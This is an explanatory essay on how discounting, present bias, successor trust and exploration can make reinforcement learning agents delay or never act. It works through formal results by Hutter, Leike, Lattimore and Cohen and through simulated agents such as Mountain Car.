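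The running total for the agent that acts is −5 after one step, −1 after five, 0 after six and 1 after seven, and it stays ahead of the idle agent's from then on. If the criteria include the total after every step, neither policy dominates, because idling is ahead for the first five. Acting dominates idling if the criteria include only the totals from the seventh step onwards.

The discounted return is a weighted average of these running totals, with a weight of (1−γ)γ^(T−1) on the total after step T. At γ = 0.8, 67% of the weight is on the first five totals, which are lower for acting than for never acting.

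An agent that does not know its environment can also compare policies by their discounted value in each environment it might face. A policy that is undominated in this sense is called Pareto optimal. Hutter had proved that AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises its expected discounted reward across all computable environments (roughly, those a computer program could simulate), is Pareto optimal. Leike and Hutter (2015) then proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that every other policy is too.

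The proof for the never-act policy starts by assuming that some rival does at least as well in every computable environment and better in at least one. The two policies must then differ, so there is a situation where the rival acts and the never-act policy does not. Some computable environment leads both policies to that situation and then gives a reward of 1 at every step if the agent does nothing at that moment, and 0 at every step otherwise. The never-act policy has the higher value there, which contradicts the assumption. Leike and Hutter call such an environment a "buddy environment". Every policy has its own set of them, so a policy of endlessly repairing a machine that already works is also Pareto optimal.

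The proof doesn't depend on how heavily the agent discounts. It also works for average reward, since the two policies would average 1 and 0 in the buddy environment. Leike and Hutter also note that each buddy environment needs only finitely many states, so the result extends to much smaller classes of environments. Pareto optimality becomes informative only when the class excludes the buddy environments. Suppose the class consists of all workshops in which a repair lowers reward by between 5 and 50 and then adds 1 per step. Repairing has the higher average reward in all of them, so neglect is dominated.

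Another approach is to weight each environment's value by the environment's plausibility and add up the results into one score, so the ranking depends on the weights. Leike and Hutter show that for some weights, which they call a dogmatic prior, doing nothing scores as close as one likes to the maximum.

### When the idle agent is right

Perhaps the strongest defence of heavy discounting is that the task may really end soon, with a constant chance of 1−γ after each step. The weights on the running totals are then the probabilities of ending at each point. At γ = 0.8, an agent that accepts a loss of 5 can expect only 4 further steps of income. It finishes behind 67% of the time, level 7% and ahead 26%. Idling is then the best policy even without discounting, and a comparison over endless steps is irrelevant.

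Whether this defence holds depends on how long the task actually lasts. With a 20% chance of ending at each step, only about 1 task in 87 continues beyond 20 steps. If the true chance is 1% and the designer chose γ = 0.8 to speed up training, the idle agent gives up an expected reward of 94.

Paying may also lower the risk. Suppose it lowers the chance of ending at each step after the first from 20% to 10%. The expected income is then 8, and paying is the better policy.

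A single γ of 0.8 would miss this, but a discount factor that varies with the state and action could account for it. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, derives such a discount factor from axioms about rational choice, and says that nobody has shown that a fixed γ is suitable for general use. Pitis's example is an agent that walks forever along a cliff with three parallel paths, and can jump down a level but never climb back. The low path has a value of 100, the middle path 0 and the high path 50, and routes that combine them also have assigned values. No three-state decision process with a fixed γ below 1 can reproduce all of these values. At γ = 0.9, rewards that fit the other routes make the low path worth −30 and the middle path −20, which reverses their order. In Pitis's framework, the discount factor can exceed 1 in places, provided there is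 discounting in the long run. This supports a flexible discount factor, but doesn't show that agents should generally be more patient.

Uncertainty can also justify discounting when the task is long. Georgiev and colleagues otherwise oppose discounting, but they accept that it might be fine in highly unpredictable settings such as financial markets. Jiang and co-authors argued in 2015 that an agent with a poor model of its environment can do better by planning over a shorter horizon.

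Suppose an agent's estimate of an income can be up to 0.1 per step too high or too low, and it receives two offers, each at a price of 5. One brings a true income of 1 per step and the other brings nothing. At γ = 0.99, an error of 0.1 per step adds up to 9.9, so the agent may pay for the worthless offer. At γ = 0.8, it refuses both. At γ = 0.9, it values the worthless offer at no more than 0.9 and the good one at no less than 8.1, so it buys only the good one. If more data reduces the error to 0.01 per step, the agent also chooses correctly at γ = 0.99. In this example, model error is a good reason to prefer 0.9 to 0.99, at least until the agent has learned more, but not to go down to 0.8.

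## Proofs that too much patience, or a shifting plan, also ends in permanent delay

The agents described so far stay idle because they give later reward too little weight. An agent that gives later reward nearly its full weight can also stay idle forever if the reward for acting keeps growing while it waits. In that case, raising γ makes the delay longer. Other agents never act because their plans change from one step to the next, and for some of them no value of γ makes them act.

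### Waiting for a better offer

*General Discounting versus Average Reward* gives a small example of too much patience. An agent can take a certain action in any cycle, and its only reward comes the first time it does so. If it first acts in cycle k, it receives (k−1)/k, which is 0 in cycle 1, 1/2 in cycle 2 and 0.99 in cycle 100.

An agent that lives for m cycles and does not discount should wait until its last cycle to act, for a reward of (m−1)/m, or 0.999 if it lives for 1,000 cycles. But the longer the agent lives, the later it acts, and an agent with no last cycle waits forever. It gets a reward of 0, although acting in any cycle after the first would have given it at least 1/2.

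Each decision to wait looks reasonable on its own, but an agent that keeps choosing the better option one cycle at a time never acts. In cycle 100 it can get a reward of 0.99 by acting now or a larger reward by acting later, so it waits, and it waits in cycle 101 for the same reason. No policy is best here, because acting in any given cycle is worse than acting in the next one, and never acting is worse than acting in any cycle after the first.

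Discounting cures this agent. Waiting from cycle k to cycle k+1 raises the reward from (k−1)/k to k/(k+1), but it also multiplies the reward by γ. Another cycle of waiting is worthwhile only if γk/(k+1) > (k−1)/k, which simplifies to

γ > 1 − 1/k².

The right-hand side approaches 1 as k grows, so for any γ below 1 the agent eventually stops waiting. It acts in the first cycle whose number is at least 1/√(1−γ), the square root of its effective horizon.

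| Discount factor γ | Best cycle to act | Reward collected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 4 | 0.75 |
| 0.99 | 10 or 11 (a tie) | 0.90 or 0.91 |
| 0.9999 | 100 or 101 (a tie) | 0.99 |
| 1 (no discounting) | never | 0 |

The collected reward approaches 1 as γ approaches 1, but it is 0 when γ equals 1. A designer therefore can't assume that removing discounting will work like setting γ very close to 1. There is also no Blackwell-optimal policy here, meaning one that is optimal for every γ close enough to 1. Whichever cycle a policy acts in, a later cycle is better for some γ closer to 1. The usual guarantee that a Blackwell-optimal policy exists requires a finite number of states, and here every cycle is a new state with its own payoff.

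Hutter (2003) had already made this point in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, under the heading "Immortal agents are lazy". In his example, √l consecutive days of work entitle an agent to l days off. A working day brings a reward of 0 and an earned day off brings 1. An agent with 420 days to live does best to work for 20 days and take the other 400 off. Alternating two days of work with four days off would bring a total reward of only 280. The longer the agent lives, the longer it should work before its first holiday. Despite the heading, an agent that lives forever works forever, for a total reward of 0. With γ = 0.99 and a single holiday allowed, it would work for 19 days and then take 361 off.

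Hutter attributes part of the failure to the environment, because the reward on a given day can depend on work done arbitrarily long before. He expects an unlimited horizon to cause no harm in environments without such long-range effects, but offers no proof.

### A stock that grows faster than discounting shrinks it

In the lazy agent's example, any γ below 1 is enough to make the agent act because the reward can never exceed 1. If the reward can grow without limit, a γ below 1 may not be enough. Tannira and Bettencourt describe an agent that lives off a stock growing by a factor A per step. A unit that the agent keeps for t steps and then consumes is worth (γA)ᵗ today. The agent therefore consumes everything at once if γA is below 1, but if γA is above 1, the value rises with every step and the agent never consumes anything.

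With growth of 5% a step, an agent with γ = 0.96 is just above the boundary. It values a unit kept for 100 steps at 2.2 and a unit kept for 200 steps at 4.9, so it keeps waiting and its total reward is zero.

Hoarding like this requires growth by a constant percentage. If the reward grows by a constant amount instead, say from 1 to 2 to 3, each step adds a smaller fraction than the last, so discounting eventually outweighs the growth. An agent with γ = 0.9 then waits about 10 steps, and one with γ = 0.99 waits about 100. A limit on storage also ends the waiting. If the stock starts at 1 and cannot exceed 1,000, the agent with γ = 0.96 consumes it after about 140 steps, when it can grow almost no further.

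Whether a patient agent hoards also depends on its reward function. Tannira and Bettencourt consider an agent whose reward is the logarithm of what it consumes, so each extra unit in the same step adds less reward than the one before. It does best by consuming a share 1−γ of its stock at every step, whatever the growth rate. With γ = 0.99 and growth of 5%, it consumes 1% of its stock per step, and the amount rises by about 4% each step. A designer who wants a patient agent that doesn't hoard could therefore change the reward instead of γ.

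### An agent that always plans to act next

Lattimore and Hutter construct a two-step agent that always plans to act in the next step, whereas the hoarder and the lazy agent never settle on a time to act. The payoffs are those of the lazy agent with the first cycle removed, so acting earns 1/2 in step 1, 2/3 in step 2 and 3/4 in step 3.

In step 1, the agent counts the rewards of steps 1 and 2 in full and ignores all others. Acting now would earn 1/2 and acting in step 2 would earn 2/3, so it waits, intending to act in step 2. When step 2 arrives, it counts only the rewards of steps 2 and 3, compares 2/3 with 3/4, and waits again. It repeats this forever and collects nothing. An agent with a constant γ of 0.9 decides at the start to act in step 3, still wants to when step 3 arrives, and collects 3/4.

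Looking further ahead doesn't help as long as the window moves with the agent. With a window of 100 steps, the agent always plans to act 99 steps from now, so it never acts. With a window of one step, it acts immediately and earns 1/2, so in this environment a myopic agent does better than one that plans ahead. A window that ends on a fixed date also works, because the agent acts on that date. Lattimore and Hutter note that game-playing programs often search to a fixed depth, which amounts to a moving window. This rarely seems to cause serious trouble, presumably because few games reward delay in this way.

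Lattimore and Hutter also prove that an agent is time-consistent exactly when its later self gives the remaining steps the same relative weights as its earlier self did. Unlike a moving window, a constant γ meets this condition, because each passing step divides all the remaining weights by γ. If the weights depend only on the length of the delay, a constant γ is the only consistent choice, a result they credit to Strotz.

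Weights can also depend on the date, which allows an agent to consistently become more farsighted with age. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* suggests weighting the reward in cycle k by 1/k², which makes the effective horizon grow in proportion to the agent's age. Given the same choice as the lazy agent, this agent acts in cycle 2, where the weighted reward is 1/8, compared with 2/27 in cycle 3.

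Simply raising γ as the agent ages is not consistent, and it can bring back permanent delay. Suppose the lazy agent uses γ = 1 − 1/(k+1)² in cycle k, which is 0.75 in cycle 1 and 0.99 in cycle 9. By the formula above, its best plan in cycle k is to act in cycle k+1 or, equally well, in k+2. It plans this way in every cycle, so it never acts, even though γ is always below 1.

Very small inconsistencies in discounting do limited harm. Lattimore and Hutter show that the loss, measured by the agent's initial discounting, is at most about the sum of the changes in its weights from one step to the next. Rounding errors in a constant γ are therefore not a concern, but a small change that recurs at every step can add up to a large loss.

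### Present bias

Economists have studied a recurring change of this kind in people. O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999), in *Doing It Now or Later*, use a model in which a person at step t values a stream of rewards u at

uₜ + β(δuₜ₊₁ + δ²uₜ₊₂ + …).

Here δ is an ordinary discount factor, and β is an extra reduction that applies equally to everything after the present step. With β = 1 the person discounts in the standard way. With β below 1 the person has a present bias, because a reward suddenly gains weight when its moment arrives. (Hyperbolic discounting, which appears in the simulations described later, has a similar effect.)

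Much depends on whether the person foresees this change. A naive person believes β will equal 1 from the next step on, while a sophisticated person knows they will be just as biased at every later step.

An artificial agent with β = 0.8 and δ = 0.9 faces a task that gives a reward of −6 when the agent does it and 10 one step later. Acting now is worth −6 + 0.8 × 0.9 × 10 = 1.2, while acting at the next step is worth 0.8 × (0.9 × −6 + 0.81 × 10) = 2.16, so the agent prefers to wait a step. If it is naive, it expects to act then, because without the bias (β = 1) the task would be worth 3 immediately and only 2.7 a step later. But at the next step the biased values are again 1.2 and 2.16, and the agent puts the task off again. It never does the task, although at every step it would rather do it immediately than never.

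A sophisticated agent considers how long the delay will actually last. Waiting d steps is worth 2.4 × 0.9ᵈ, which is 1.28 for six steps and 1.15 for seven, so the agent prefers a six-step delay to acting now, but not a seven-step delay. If its expectations are consistent, every seventh self acts and the six in between wait, so the delay is at most six steps.

In O'Donoghue and Rabin's model the task has a deadline, so a naive person delays until the last moment rather than forever. In one of their examples, a person must write a report on one of the next four Saturdays and miss that day's film. The films get better each week, with values of 3, 5, 8 and 13. A person with no present bias writes the report on the first Saturday and misses the worst film. With β = 0.5, missing today's film, worth 3, feels worse than missing next week's, which is worth 5 but counts as only 2.5. A naive person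 delays for the same reason on each of the first three Saturdays and misses the best film. A sophisticated person foresees that delaying past the second Saturday would lead to missing the best film, so they write the report on the second Saturday.

Even a small bias can cause permanent delay. In the numerical example above, the naive agent never acts if β is below about 0.952. At β = 0.95, acting now is worth 2.55 and waiting one step is worth 2.565, so the agent keeps waiting for a perceived gain of 0.015 and never does the task. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove a general version for tasks with an immediate cost. As β approaches 1, the greatest possible loss to a sophisticated person shrinks to zero, but a naive person can still lose almost as much as the limits on costs and rewards allow.

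An agent that knows about its bias can still procrastinate if it underestimates that bias. *Naive Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting* (Sarver, 2024) studies such partly naive agents. For any given task, a small enough error about β doesn't change the agent's behaviour, but for any error, however small, there is some task on which the agent procrastinates badly. In the running example, an agent with β = 0.8 that expects its later selves to have β = 0.81 still acts within six steps. If it expects 0.82, it thinks that one of its next six selves will act, finds that delay acceptable at every step, and so never acts.

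Changing the ordinary discount factor, δ, does not help here. With β = 0.8 and these payoffs, waiting one step beats acting now by at least 0.88 for every δ from 0 to 1. A deadline would help, or a device that forces the later self to act. But O'Donoghue and Rabin point out that naive people see no reason to pay for such a device, because they already expect to behave well.

When the reward comes first and the cost later, present bias makes people act too soon. With a single free ticket for the same four films and β = 0.5, the naive person sees the film worth 8 instead of waiting for the one worth 13. The sophisticated person sees the one worth 3 because they expect that any later self would also give in early.

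### Relying on a successor

Even a fully sophisticated agent can delay forever if it keeps changing its mind about which later self will act. Sarver describes an agent that would accept one step of delay but would rather act now than wait two steps. Two patterns are possible, with the agent acting at either every odd step or every even step. If it believes in the even pattern at odd steps and the odd pattern at even steps, it always expects to act at the next step, so it never acts. Models of present bias usually exclude this case by holding beliefs about later selves fixed from step to step.

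The procrastination paradox involves the same kind of misplaced trust, but between separate machines that share a goal. Suppose the goal is that somebody presses a button at some time. A new machine takes over at every step and presses the button only if it cannot prove that the button will be pressed anyway. The current machine reasons that its successor has the same goal and makes no errors in its proofs, so the successor will either press the button or have a proof that a later machine will. The button will be pressed in either case, so the current machine does not press it. Every machine reasons this way, and the button is never pressed.

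The reasoning fails because each machine relies on the next one's conclusion, and no machine ever presses. Let Bₙ be the claim that some machine presses at step n or later. If machine n doesn't press, Bₙ is true exactly when Bₙ₊₁ is true. When no machine ever presses, all the claims are false, but treating them all as true also satisfies this condition. The machines accept them as true, and comparing each claim with the next cannot reveal the error.

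In *The Procrastination Paradox*, Yudkowsky (2013) reports a theorem by Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong about chains like this. If every theory in an infinite series contains the standard axioms of arithmetic and proves that the next theory is sound, meaning that it proves only truths, then none of them correctly describes the ordinary whole numbers. They fit only "nonstandard" number systems, which contain extra numbers larger than every ordinary one. The machines can prove without contradiction that the button will be pressed, but the step at which this happens may be one of those extra numbers, which no machine ever reaches.

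A known last step solves the problem. The last machine has no successor, so it has to press the button, and every earlier machine was right to rely on it. Real machines will have only finitely many successors, but that does not remove the paradox if the end comes without warning, because the last machine will then have left the button to a successor that never arrives.

Discounting helps because it makes an earlier press worth more. If a press now is worth 1 and a press t steps from now is worth γᵗ, leaving the button to a successor is worth at most γ, so the machine on duty presses it immediately. Discounting also rules out the false but consistent beliefs. If nobody presses, the value of the expected press must grow by a factor of 1/γ at each step. At γ = 0.9, if a machine valued the expected press at 0.5 in step 1, its successors would have to value it at more than 1 by step 8. No press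 is ever worth more than 1, so the only consistent value is zero.

The fix is weaker if pressing carries a penalty that each machine would rather leave to its successors. With γ = 0.9 and a penalty of 0.2, pressing now is worth 0.8. Leaving it to the next machine is worth 0.9, to the one after that 0.81, and to the third 0.73. Machines with correct beliefs about one another therefore delay by at most two steps. If each machine wrongly expects the next one to press, they delay forever at this γ too.

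Only the impatient agent needs a higher γ. In the table, an agent's "selves" are the agent at different steps, or the successive machines. A self endorses never acting if no other plan would be better by its own weights.

| Mechanism | What the agent intends | Does any self endorse never acting? | Change of γ that helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impatience, as with the worn machine at γ = 0.5 | Never to act | Yes, all of them | Raise it |
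| Hutter's lazy agent, without discounting | To act later, on no particular date | No | Any constant γ below 1 |
| Stock growing by a factor A, with γA above 1 | To consume later, on no particular date | No | Lower it below 1/A |
| Moving two-step window | To act at the next step | No | Replace the window with a constant γ below 1 |
| Lazy agent whose γ rises with age | To act in the next cycle | No | Keep it constant |
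| Naive present bias, with β = 0.8 | To act at the next step | No | None; β has to rise above about 0.952 |
| Trust in successors | To leave the action to a successor | No | Any γ below 1 if acting is free; otherwise beliefs about successors must also be correct |

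## How heavy discounting stops an agent from exploring

Most of the agents so far have known what each action would bring. An agent that has to find out must try unfamiliar actions, which usually means giving up a reward it could have had now. The information it gains only helps it make better choices later, and a low γ shrinks that later benefit just as it shrinks the benefit of a repair.

### The price of a single try

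Tannira and Bettencourt work out a simple case. A safe option gives a reward of 0.5 at every step. A risky option is either good and always gives 1, or bad and always gives 0. The agent assigns a 0.2 probability to the risky option being good, and trying it once shows which it is.

The try earns 0.2 on average instead of 0.5, so it costs 0.3. If the option turns out to be good, the agent switches to it and gains 0.5 on every later step. If it is bad, the agent returns to the safe option and loses nothing more. The expected gain is therefore 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 per later step. As with the repair, the agent accepts only if

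0.1 × γ/(1−γ) > 0.3, which means γ > 0.75.

The same condition can take the form of an index. For a risky option that is good with probability ψ (psi), the index is

ν = ψ/(1 − γ + γψ).

The index is the safe payoff at which the agent is indifferent between the two options, so the agent tries the risky option only if the index exceeds the safe option's payoff. With ψ = 0.2, the index is 0.2 at γ = 0, 0.33 at γ = 0.5, exactly 0.5 at γ = 0.75 and 0.71 at γ = 0.9. The excess over 0.2 is the value of the information.

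Trying the risky option raises the expected long-run average reward from 0.5 to 0.6, since the agent ends up with 1 per step with probability 0.2 and 0.5 per step otherwise. An agent with γ below 0.75 still never tries it. If the safe option is the null action, idling reveals nothing about the risky one, so the agent's estimate stays at 0.2 and it makes the same choice at every later step. A list of ten such untried options would not help either. The last one is not worth trying by itself, so its availability adds nothing to the value of trying the one before it, and the same reasoning applies back to the first.

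As before, inaction depends on an early loss. If the null action had a reward of 0, the agent would try the risky option even at γ = 0.

The longer the odds against the risky option, the higher γ must be for the agent to try it. When the safe option gives a reward of 0.5, the effective horizon 1/(1−γ) must exceed those odds. This means more than 4 steps at 4 to 1 against, and more than 99 steps, or a γ of about 0.99, at 99 to 1.

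### Giving up on the better option

In practice, a single try rarely shows whether the risky option is good or bad. Suppose the safe option still gives a reward of 0.5, but a good risky option now gives 1 on 80% of tries and a bad one on only 20%, with 0 otherwise. The agent starts by giving "good" and "bad" equal probability and updates after each try. If it has seen one more failure than successes, the probability of "good" drops to 1 in 5. If it has seen two more failures than successes, the probability drops to 1 in 17.

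At some point, giving up becomes the agent's best choice. The table shows that point for a Bayes-optimal agent, which updates its beliefs by the rules of probability and maximises its expected discounted reward.

| Discount factor γ | Gives up when failures exceed successes by | Chance of giving up on a good option |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 25% |
| 0.9 | 2 | 6.3% |
| 0.99 | 3 | 1.6% |
| 0.999 | 5 | 0.1% |

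Giving up on the risky option is permanent, because the safe option provides no new evidence about it. An agent that abandons a good option loses 0.3 per step forever. This choice is still optimal under the agent's discounted objective, because the expected loss from another try exceeds the discounted value of the information. A higher γ makes this outcome rarer, but its probability stays above zero for any γ below 1.

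Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *General Time Consistent Discounting*, describe the general pattern using regret, the total reward an agent misses compared with the best policy. In problems like this one, the regret of a Bayes-optimal agent with a constant γ grows linearly with the number of steps, while that of other algorithms grows only logarithmically. The Bayes-optimal agent stops exploring after a certain amount because discounting gives too little weight to the later benefits of knowing more.

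A discount function whose horizon grows with the agent's age can lead the agent to explore again. An agent that gave up on an option at three net failures would find it worth trying again once its effective horizon passed roughly 140 steps. A constant γ of 0.99 keeps the horizon shorter than that, but an ever-growing horizon eventually passes it. According to Lattimore and Hutter, regret with a growing horizon can, under certain conditions, grow more slowly than the number of steps.

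### What endless exploration can guarantee

Every policy is Pareto optimal over the class of all computable environments, so learning agents need a stricter standard. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) propose two in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*. A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if its discounted value approaches the best value achievable from the agent's current situation. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the gap between these values, averaged over time, approaches zero, which allows serious mistakes as long as they become increasingly rare.

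Both standards are hard to meet. Lattimore and Hutter prove that for any computable discount function, no policy is strongly optimal in every deterministic computable environment. Suppose idling pays 0.5 and acting pays 0. After some point, a strongly optimal agent must never act three steps in a row. A second environment is identical up to that point, but afterward three steps of acting in a row would make acting pay 1 forever. At γ = 0.9, starting to act and continuing forever is worth 0.73 on a scale where a reward of 1 at every step is worth 1, while idling is worth 0.5. The agent never discovers this because it no longer acts three steps in a row.

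An agent can meet the weak standard with a constant γ. Lattimore and Hutter construct an agent that usually follows its best current model but sometimes takes a burst of random actions. At step t it starts a burst with probability 1/t, and the burst lasts about log t steps. The bursts eventually outlast any fixed horizon, while the share of time they take up shrinks to zero. No computer could run this agent exactly. A computable policy without randomness can't meet even the weak standard, because some computable environment predicts its every action and rewards only the alternative.

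No policy meets even the weak standard when the reward at step k has weight 1/(k(k+1)). As with the 1/k² weights, the horizon grows with the agent's age, so an agent of age t has to explore for about t steps to discover everything relevant to its discounted reward. Repeatedly exploring for that long would take up a fixed fraction of its lifetime.

Looking further ahead helped the agent with two options, but it makes asymptotic optimality harder to achieve. This standard measures reward by the agent's own discounting, so an agent that gives less weight to future rewards has less to discover. For example, an agent with γ = 0.5 that knows everything about the worn machine and leaves it alone forever is asymptotically optimal.

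The guarantee also implies little about any realistic length of time. To rule out an average shortfall of 0.1, the proof relies on bursts of 6 steps at γ = 0.5, 36 steps at γ = 0.9 and 368 steps at γ = 0.99. If we take the logarithm to base 2, the bursts reach 6 steps around step 64, 36 steps around step 69 billion, and 368 steps at a step whose number has 111 digits.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, later found an agent, Inq, that meets the strong standard in all computable environments, including random ones, provided the agent's horizon is bounded. This is consistent with the earlier proof, which covers only policies that fix one action for each history. Inq decides at random whether to explore, and is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more.

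Agents of this kind explore more than their discounted reward justifies. In Thompson sampling, a weakly optimal method, the agent picks one hypothesis at random, according to its current beliefs, and acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true. With the one-try option from earlier, it picks "good" with probability 0.2 each time, so it tries the option after about five rounds on average, even at γ = 0.5, where a Bayes-optimal agent would never try it.

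### Beliefs the agent never tests

An agent can also avoid exploring because it expects disaster, in which case discounting the future less doesn't help. Leike and Hutter show that their dogmatic prior can make a Bayes-optimal agent stick to any chosen computable policy, including one of never acting.

Suppose an agent gives about 1% of its weight to ordinary beliefs about its environment, where each reward lies between 0 and 1, and about 99% to a second hypothesis. The second hypothesis predicts zero reward forever from the moment the agent acts. Until then, it makes the same predictions as the ordinary beliefs, so no evidence shifts the weights while the agent idles.

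This agent values acting at about 0.01 at most, on a scale where a reward of 1 at every step is worth 1, because only the ordinary beliefs allow for any reward after acting. If it expects idling to be worth more than that, it idles, even if acting would in fact bring a reward of 1 at every step. This is true at both γ = 0.5 and γ = 0.999. The agent may start acting only if the value it expects from idling falls to about 0.01 or less, since it then has almost nothing to lose.

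Leike and Hutter describe an agent that earns a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. A dogmatic prior can keep the agent following a policy that gets one bit in three right, although random guessing would get half right.

The result holds at every γ only if the disaster begins immediately. Suppose idling earns 0.5 per step, while acting earns 1 on the first step and almost certainly nothing afterwards. In normalized value, acting is worth about 1−γ and idling is worth 0.5, so an agent with γ below about 0.5 acts. Leike and Hutter similarly remark that a prediction agent that counts only the current step is so shortsighted that "no threat of hell can deter it".

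Leike and Hutter call such a dogmatic prior unnatural, but they know of no principled way to exclude it. Priors over all computable environments usually favour short programs, and which programs are short depends on the programming language. If the dogmatic prior keeps 1% of its weight on the ordinary beliefs, a program from the ordinary language needs only 7 extra bits to run in the dogmatic language. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* also gives a prior that stops a computable relative of AIXI from acting at all. This agent follows only policies whose value it can bound by a formal proof, and the prior makes every such proof impossible.

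One important exception is an agent that knows its environment is a Markov decision process in which it can always get from any state to any other. No action can lead to permanent disaster there, so the dogmatic hypothesis is excluded from the start. Leike and Hutter cite a proof that a Bayes-optimal agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in this case if its effective horizon grows without limit, but the proof doesn't cover a constant γ.

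### When exploring is fatal

In real environments, an agent can make mistakes that it can't undo. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that if an agent explores thoroughly enough to be strongly asymptotically optimal, every event either happens at some point or becomes permanently out of reach. The theorem assumes that the environment never lets the agent settle into near-maximal reward forever.

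One such event is the agent's own destruction, so the agent will either be destroyed or become unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call an agent in the second state "incapacitated". They note that even a pen gives a person the means of self-destruction, so an agent with no such means must have lost most of its abilities.

The agent ends up this way because it can never rule out that some untried course of action leads to much higher reward, so it has to keep trying everything. If each round of exploration carries a 1% chance of destruction, the agent has a 37% chance of surviving 100 rounds and a 0.7% chance of surviving 500. Too much exploration can therefore also end in permanent inaction. Lattimore and Hutter point out that an agent in a trap it cannot leave still meets the optimality standard, because no policy could do better from there.

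The theorem applies to agents that cannot rule out any computable environment in advance, so I think it is less alarming for an agent with reliable background knowledge. An agent that knows which experiments are harmless can run only those. It may then miss a better policy that it could find only through other experiments, and its safety depends on the background knowledge being right.

Heavy discounting also reduces exploration, but it doesn't reliably prevent dangerous choices. Suppose an agent that earns 0.5 per step gets a one-off offer of 0.6 for this step, with a 10% chance of earning nothing ever after. The offer gains 0.1 now and loses an expected 0.05 on each later step, so the agent accepts if γ is below 2/3. At γ = 0.6 it accepts this dangerous offer but refuses the harmless 0.3 experiment with the risky option.

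Cohen and colleagues propose leaving exploration to a mentor, such as a person who can choose actions for the agent. Their agent, Mentee, hands over control more often when it expects to learn more from doing so. They prove that its performance eventually at least matches the mentor's, while the probability of handing over control falls to zero. In a simple simulated environment with irreversible mistakes and a weak mentor, Mentee did better than both the mentor and the existing asymptotically optimal agents.

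The guarantee depends on what the mentor does. A mentor who always idles will never show whether the risky option is good, and an agent matches that mentor by earning 0.5 per step. A mentor who tries the option can provide information that an agent with γ = 0.5 would never have explored to get, and if the option is good, the agent will then use it at any γ. A mentor helps less with the worn machine, because an agent with γ = 0.5 would leave it alone even after watching many successful repairs.

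## Experiments with simulated agents and language models

In *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation* (2017), Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues varied how a simulated agent discounted future rewards. They gave the agent full knowledge of its environment to separate the effects of discounting from those of poor exploration.

### An agent that knows the way and stays put

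The environment has two actions. The first gives a reward of 4 every time. The second gives nothing until the agent has chosen it six times in a row, and then gives 1,000. The first action is the closest thing here to a null action, although it earns 4 instead of 0. Over 200 steps, an agent that always chooses the first action collects 792, and one that always chooses the second collects 33,000.

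The agent planned with Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates thousands of possible futures and picks the most promising action. With a constant γ, it always took the small reward at 0.4 or below, always went for the large one at 0.6 or above, and switched between the two at 0.5. It never departed from its previous plan at any of these values.

Lamont and colleagues then tried hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward d steps away a weight of 1/(1+κd). The weight drops quickly at first and more slowly later. At κ = 1.8, the agent planned at every step to take the small reward once more and then leave for the large one. It broke this plan all 200 times and collected a total reward of 792, the same as an agent with γ = 0.1. Lattimore and Hutter's theoretical two-step agent shifts its plan in the same way.

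The third kind, power discounting, weights the reward at step t by t^(−1.01), so the effective horizon grows with the agent's age. This agent took the small reward for about 100 steps, then alternated between the two, and finally went only for the large reward, earning 15,412 in total. On a poster about the same work, Lamont and colleagues attribute the switch to the growing horizon.

The agent behaves as the theory describes, but the parameter values do not fit the formulas in the paper. A higher κ should mean heavier discounting, yet the agent went for the large reward only when κ was above 1.8. At κ = 1.8, leaving at once is worth 100 and leaving one step later is worth about 89, so an exact planner would leave. The formula does produce procrastination at κ = 10, because leaving after one more step is worth 20.4, compared with 19.6 for leaving now and 18.4 for leaving after two. Under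 power discounting, the large reward is worth about 164 at the first step, compared with about 10 for seven steps of the small one, so the growing horizon cannot explain the first 100 steps. With a constant γ, an exact planner would switch at about 0.36. The mismatch may come from the approximate search, or the program may have used slightly different formulas. The simulation therefore illustrates procrastination well but does not reliably show when it begins.

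Hyperbolic discounting is not always a mistake. In *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019) explain that it follows from treating γ as a survival probability when the risk per step is constant but unknown. If the possible risks follow an exponential distribution with mean k, the average chance of surviving t steps is 1/(1+kt). But the agent should lower its estimate of the risk as it survives. If the estimate starts at k = 10, it falls to about 0.9 after one step, and the agent then leaves for the large reward as planned. If the agent instead resets the estimate to 10 at every step, it procrastinates.

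### A car that learns to stand still

An agent that has to learn its task can also stop for reasons unrelated to discounting. The standard example is Mountain Car, in which a simulated car has to climb out of a valley. Its engine is too weak to drive straight up the slope, so it must first rock back and forth to build up speed.

In the continuous version of Mountain Car, the agent chooses a force between −1 and 1 at each step. The *Mountain Car Continuous* documentation page of Gymnasium, a widely used library of test environments, lists a penalty of 0.1 times the square of the force at every step and a reward of 100 for reaching the top. An attempt ends after at most 999 steps, and a car that stands still throughout scores 0.

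An untrained agent pushes the car more or less at random. If its forces are spread evenly between −1 and 1, their squares average a third, so an attempt that never reaches the top scores about −33. Training then favours smaller forces because they lose less, which makes the car even less likely to reach the top. The documentation of an earlier version, Gym's *MountainCarContinuous v0*, warns that an agent that doesn't find the target soon enough will learn that "it is better not to move".

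Whether this conclusion is a mistake depends on γ. Suppose the car can reach the top with 100 steps at full force and has no better option. Without discounting, the trip earns 100 − 10 = 90. With discounting, it is worth

100γ⁹⁹ − 0.1(1−γ¹⁰⁰)/(1−γ),

which is positive only for γ above about 0.964. At γ = 0.99 the trip is worth about 31, so a car that stands still has failed to explore. At γ = 0.95 it is worth about −1.4, so standing still is the best policy and exploration would not change it. The penalty on force contributes in both cases. Without it, a car that had never found the top would still have no reason to stop moving.

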